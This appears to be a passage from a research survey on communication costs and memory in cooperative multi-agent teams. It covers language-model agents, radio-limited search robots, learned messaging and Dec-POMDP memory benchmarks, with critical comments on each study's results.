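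A learned agent's memory is usually a list of numbers that a recurrent network updates after every observation, much as a controller moves between its nodes, while a language-model agent keeps its past as text. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) adds two limits to the Dec-POMDP tuple. The length of the context window (how much text the model can read at once) limits the agent's memory, and the maximum length of a response limits its messages, which are part of its actions.

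Researchers also have no optimal value to compare a team's score with, and usually no upper bound. They compare one trained team with another, so a difference in score can come from the messages or from how well the training went. In the small grid experiment of Liu and colleagues, for example, a learning team that shared everything without penalty scored lower than one that was penalized for its messages.

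### Messages that take time

*From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim et al., 2026) studies language-model agents that choose at each step between acting and sending a message. Messages arrive one step later. In the main test, C-WAH, two agents in a simulated house have to find three to five items, such as a cupcake and an apple, and put them in one place within 250 steps. Each agent sees only the room it is in and can't see inside closed cupboards.

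The PCE method uses the language model in three stages. The model first proposes an action and gives reasons for it. It then turns the assumptions in those reasons into a tree of true-or-false branches, such as "the cupcake is in the living room", with an action at the end of each branch. Finally, it estimates how likely each branch is, how much its action would help if the branch were true, and the action's cost in walking distance or message length. The agent takes the action with the highest likelihood × gain − cost. This resembles the myopic value rule, with a language model's guesses in place of probabilities.

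The table shows results with the model GPT-4o mini. The first four rows are earlier language-model systems.

| | Steps to finish | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoELA | 60.4 | 9.9 |
| CaPo | 60.8 | 8.7 |
| CoTS | 64.0 | 10.2 |
| REVECA | 46.8 | 6.0 |
| PCE | 42.8 | 1.7 |
| PCE without messages | 45.4 | 0 |
| PCE, asking before acting | 46.7 | 4.8 |

PCE finishes first and sends the fewest messages of the systems that talk, but its silent version also beats all four earlier systems. Most of PCE's lead therefore comes from better planning. The fair measure of its messages is the comparison with the silent version, where 1.7 messages save 2.6 steps, or about 1.5 steps per message after subtracting the time spent on sending them. (The paper prints the same score, 46.69, for the version that asks first and for one without the assumption tree, so one of the two may be a misprint.)

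The pattern was similar when twelve people each worked with an agent. The pairs needed 72.4 steps when the agent used PCE, 75.7 when it was silent and 114.3 when it sent a message before every physical action.

In a second test, TDW-MAT, two agents carry ten objects to a goal within 3,000 steps. PCE delivered 87.5% of the objects and sent 3.6 messages, while REVECA, the best earlier system, delivered 81.3% and sent 43.8. These results compare PCE only with earlier systems, so they don't separate the effect of speaking less from the effect of planning better. PCE also used 75% more tokens than CoELA, because the count includes the model's internal reasoning as well as its messages.

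### Messages that use up a radio channel

In *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams*, Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues (2026) penalize use of the radio channel. Six agents search a 32 × 32 grid for eight survivors. Each agent senses the 5 × 5 area around it, detects a survivor with probability 0.85 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.05. The team declares a survivor at 99% certainty. If every cell starts with a probability of 8 in 1,024 of holding a survivor, reaching that threshold takes four detections without a miss, so the agents benefit from pooling their observations. A base station combines the reports it receives and broadcasts the result, which becomes common information.

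Communication is measured in channel uses, the smallest unit of radio transmission, and each agent has 100 per step. An agent can announce a survivor or its next target in 18 bits, or send sensor evidence in 34 bits or more. It sends a message if the message's estimated value to its teammates exceeds the penalty for the channel uses that a successful delivery is likely to take. It sends more valuable messages at slower, more reliable rates.

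| What the team sends | Steps to find everyone | Channel uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only announcements of survivors | 188.6 | 700 |
| English status reports | 150.6 | 90,400 |
| Raw sensor data | 133.7 | 79,300 |
| A compact update every step | 78.7 | 41,300 |
| Messages worth their price | 72.9 | 12,100 |
| Everything, instantly and for free | 61.0 | not counted |

An English report takes about 1,480 bits and occupies an agent's radio for at least eight steps, so an announcement of a survivor waits 33 steps on average. Rezazadeh and colleagues call the comparison with English illustrative, since a short code is bound to beat a paragraph of English. By a rough calculation, priced messages save about 10 steps per 1,000 channel uses relative to a team that only announces survivors, and English reports save 0.4.

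Their main comparison is stricter. They tuned 38 schedules that send compact updates at fixed intervals, some of which skip unimportant updates, and picked the one that met a common target with the fewest channel uses. They then froze all the settings and ran 100 new missions. The priced messages needed 1.2 to 8.5 times fewer channel uses than that schedule. The reduction was smallest in the ordinary search and largest in a rescue task with deadlines and a weak signal. When every packet carried a 16-bit header, the advantage in the ordinary search disappeared. With a very strong signal, teams that sent an update every step finished about 10 steps sooner, which fits the earlier result that a team loses little by sharing everything when messages take few resources to send.

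Of the four main studies in this section, this one best isolates the cost of messages. Its teams have the same sensors, rule for choosing targets and base station, and differ only in what they send, when and at what rate.

Estimating each message's value carefully mattered little in experiments by Rezazadeh and colleagues. They compared a value that predicts how each teammate would react with cruder ones, such as the message's length in bits or the age of its information. At equal channel use, the careful estimate was significantly better in one of fifteen comparisons, and that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In a sample of 914 decisions, a single message changed a teammate's next target only 6–12% of the time. The value still has to be related to the message's content. When the researchers shuffled the values to break this relation, the team made about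 1.75 times as many channel uses in the ordinary search as the best fixed schedule.

Language models play only a small part in the study. In one test, they replaced the rule for choosing targets in three of the six agents and picked from five candidates. The priced messages still needed 3.2 to 3.5 times fewer channel uses than sending a compact update every step, compared with 3.0 times for a team without language models. The models never wrote a message or decided when to send one, so the test doesn't show how well they would do either.

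*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) takes the same approach with simulated warehouse robots. The robots follow a fixed, handwritten set of rules, and only the messages vary. Each robot goes to the nearest unfinished task that it can do and that no other robot has claimed, as far as it knows. The experiment compares eight types of message content and drops a varying share of the messages. A scheme counts as sufficient if its success rate is within five percentage points of the rate for a team that broadcasts everything at every step.

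When each task suited only one of four robots, the robots needed no communication because they never competed for a task. With 24 tasks, eight robots had a success rate of 96.3% when they announced which tasks they had claimed and completed. These messages used about 739 bits per robot decision, counting each message once per recipient, or 0.54% of the traffic of the full broadcast. The experiment did not establish whether fewer bits would be enough.

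These robots exist only in simulation, and no trial on physical robots appears to have measured both communication cost and the reward that messages bring. The warehouse simulation leaves out retransmissions, congestion and limits on radio range, all of which would affect communication cost on real hardware.

### When more messages don't help

In theory, agents that all see the full state have nothing to tell each other. Consistent with this, a language-model agent in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026) that talked to its partner did about as well as a silent one when both partners could see all the objects, and clearly better when each saw only some of them.

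A message is also useless if the receiver already has its content. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) gave every agent in a programming team a tool for messaging the others. The tool did not change the scores of teams built on the two stronger models beyond noise, and it lowered the scores of teams built on the weakest by 4.4 to 7.1 points. The stronger models wrote up to 3.4 times as much text per task as the weakest without improving their scores. In the strongest teams, 84% of the messages went from workers to the lead agent, mostly as status reports on work whose outcome the lead would receive anyway.

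Extra information can even do harm. Pynadath and Tambe proved that free sharing never makes a team worse off if its agents use the best policy for the information they receive. *Receiver-Specific Interventional Valuation of Semantic Atoms for Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent Communication* (Dehghani, Lübke et al., 2026) studies agents whose policies are already fixed. A roadside unit observes a simulated intersection and breaks what it sees into 8 to 10 items of 48 bits each, some of which are duplicates, out of date or in conflict with others. The unit decides which items to send to each of four vehicles, within a limit on bits per vehicle. Each vehicle then chooses once among going, slowing, braking and swerving left or right. It earns 1 for a safe and efficient choice, 0.4 for an overcautious one, 0 for an inefficient one and −1 for an unsafe one. An outdated warning could, for example,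 make a vehicle brake unnecessarily.

Sending every item raised a vehicle's expected reward by 0.374 over sending nothing, and sending the best selection for each vehicle raised it by 0.465. The best selection was the one with the highest estimated reward among all possible selections, up to 1,024 per vehicle, so chance errors in the estimates may inflate the second figure slightly. A real sender couldn't identify the best selection this way, because doing so requires simulating the scene many times with the vehicle's policy and the reward function.

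The practical version of the method trains a small network to predict how much each item would help or harm a given vehicle. The network correctly predicted whether an item helps or harms in 68% of the cases where the effect was noticeable, but its ranking of the items correlated only weakly with the true ranking (0.30). Choosing items this way still beat a random choice, and it beat a single ranking for all four vehicles whenever the limit allowed some items but not all. The experiment isolates the choice of content well because the vehicles' policies never change. However, it limits the number of bits instead of penalizing their use, and it covers only one decision, so the sender can't wait for a better moment.

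*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar design to language models. It replays stored messages from one model to three others and changes only how much of each message the receiver can read. Longer messages helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The test covers only 20 sampled steps per benchmark, too few to estimate the best length reliably.

*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a team loses because its information is divided. It uses 341 problems from law, finance, medicine and software, and identifies for each a set of facts that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for the right answer. In one condition, a single language model receives all the facts. In another, each team member receives one fact, and a coordinator questions the members one at a time before deciding. The comparison is close to one between an MPOMDP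 and a Dec-POMDP that allows messages.

Across eight models, the team's success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower than the single model's. It fell by another 19.9 points when the members had to find their facts in long documents first. A team that communicated perfectly, with no limit on messages, would have matched the single model in the first comparison. But the gap doesn't isolate message cost, because it also includes the coordinator's mistakes. The choice of problems also gives the single model a slight advantage, since Park and colleagues kept only those that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts.

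On one set of tax problems, the team did better when members who had documents but no necessary fact stayed silent. Park and colleagues also trained teams by reinforcement learning, rewarding only the quality of the final decision. Teams with a coordinator learned a compact routine that collects information from every member, while members of teams without one learned to contribute more often. These extra contributions brought more of the necessary facts into the discussion on one set of finance problems, but not on another set held out from training.

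### Messages that agents learn to write

Researchers have trained networks to write their own messages since about 2016, when CommNet and DIAL trained a team's messages and actions together. The messages were lists of numbers with no preset meaning. Some later systems let each receiver decide how much weight to give each sender, and others trained agents to send less. SeqComm (2024) made agents communicate in order of priority, so that later agents could respond to earlier ones.

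Agents can learn when to communicate without a handwritten rule. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026), a team sent about five messages per step when it discovered a target and 0.1 per step during routine navigation. Roth's rule of communicating only when a message would change the joint action would produce a similar pattern. *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (2026) reports how performance varies with the number of bits per communication round in teams whose members have different roles. Its binary messages beat the baselines at every length tested.

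*Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) extends SeqComm. Its method, SeqComm-DFL, trains each message to raise the value of the receiver's best action as much as possible over a blank message. In the paper's hospital test, three specialists treat 100 simulated patients, and each sees only the risks in one field. The team's reward per episode was between −70 and −30, compared with about −200 for Optimal Model Design, which trains agents using a learned model of the world. The paper calls this four to six times higher, but such a ratio means little for negative rewards, because adding a constant to every reward would change it.

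On four maps of a StarCraft battle game in which each agent controls one unit, SeqComm-DFL won 59–78% of battles, SeqComm won 45–65% and Optimal Model Design won 31–52%. Training was limited, so SeqComm-DFL's lead may partly reflect faster learning.

The study tests whether better training produces better messages, but it doesn't measure the value of communication itself. The main results neither penalize nor limit messages, and they don't include a version of SeqComm-DFL without communication. The algorithm as printed also computes the agents' speaking order from the full state of the world, which no agent sees during execution. The paper reports that removing each of three components lowers performance by 12%, 9.1% and 5.4% in the hospital task, and it gives the same three figures for a StarCraft map. Two such different tasks are unlikely to produce identical figures, so at least one set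 is doubtful.

### Do learned teams need memory?

Cooperative learning benchmarks are supposed to require memory, because each agent sees only part of the world. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, showed how a team can score well without it. In their Prediction Game, four agents score points by predicting each other's next action. Agents with a recurrent network scored 9.97 and agents without memory 9.59. Agents that received no observations still scored 8.94 with a recurrent network and 9.23 without. During training, the agents had all settled on predictable actions, much as the agents in Dec-Tiger can agree beforehand on which door each may open.

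When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with scripted ones, the agreement failed and every version scored between 4.0 and 4.8. They also trained new agents alongside scripted partners that repeat a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Recurrent agents learned to follow the cycles, agents without memory did worse, and agents without observations failed, so the networks could use memory when the task required it.

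In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested 37 standard scenarios. They trained each team ten times with a recurrent network and ten times without memory. They counted memory as useful if the recurrent teams scored significantly higher and their actions depended on the past as well as on the current observation.

| Benchmark | Task | Scenarios | Memory useful |
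| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPE | moving to landmarks, in some cases with messages | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX | StarCraft-style battles | 12 | 12 |
| MaBrax | several agents move the joints of one robot body | 5 | 1 |
| Hanabi | a card game in which players see only the others' cards | 1 | 0 |
| Overcooked V1 | cooking together, everything visible | 5 | 0 |
| Overcooked V2 | cooking together, some information hidden | 11 | 0 |

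Memory was useful in 16 of the 37 scenarios. The actions of recurrent agents depended on the past in all 37, so agents often remember things that don't measurably improve their score. Similarly, Sinha and colleagues found that agents with a single memory state did well on box pushing and Mars rovers.

Memory can fail to improve performance for different reasons. In Overcooked V1, agents see everything, so they have little to remember. In MaBrax, a joint's current position and speed probably determine the best movement. The Hanabi result is harder to explain, because players should benefit from remembering the clues they received. Tessera and colleagues attribute it to learning algorithms that failed to make good use of the recurrent network. Better training might therefore reveal a need for memory, but without knowing the optimal score, it is impossible to tell how far the current agents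 fall short.

The tests compare having a recurrent network with having no memory, so they don't show how reward changes as memory grows. Seo and colleagues did vary the amount of memory in PCE. With a log of the last two, three or four messages, the agents finished in 49.5, 42.8 and 49.7 steps. With the last 5, 10 or 15 actions, they took 44.4, 42.8 and 44.3 steps. Agents that remembered two or four messages were therefore slower than agents that sent none, which took 45.4 steps. It seems unlikely that one message more or less should matter so much. The differences may come from chance, since C-WAH has only ten episodes, or from tuning on the same episodes, since the default settings were the best in nearly every comparison.
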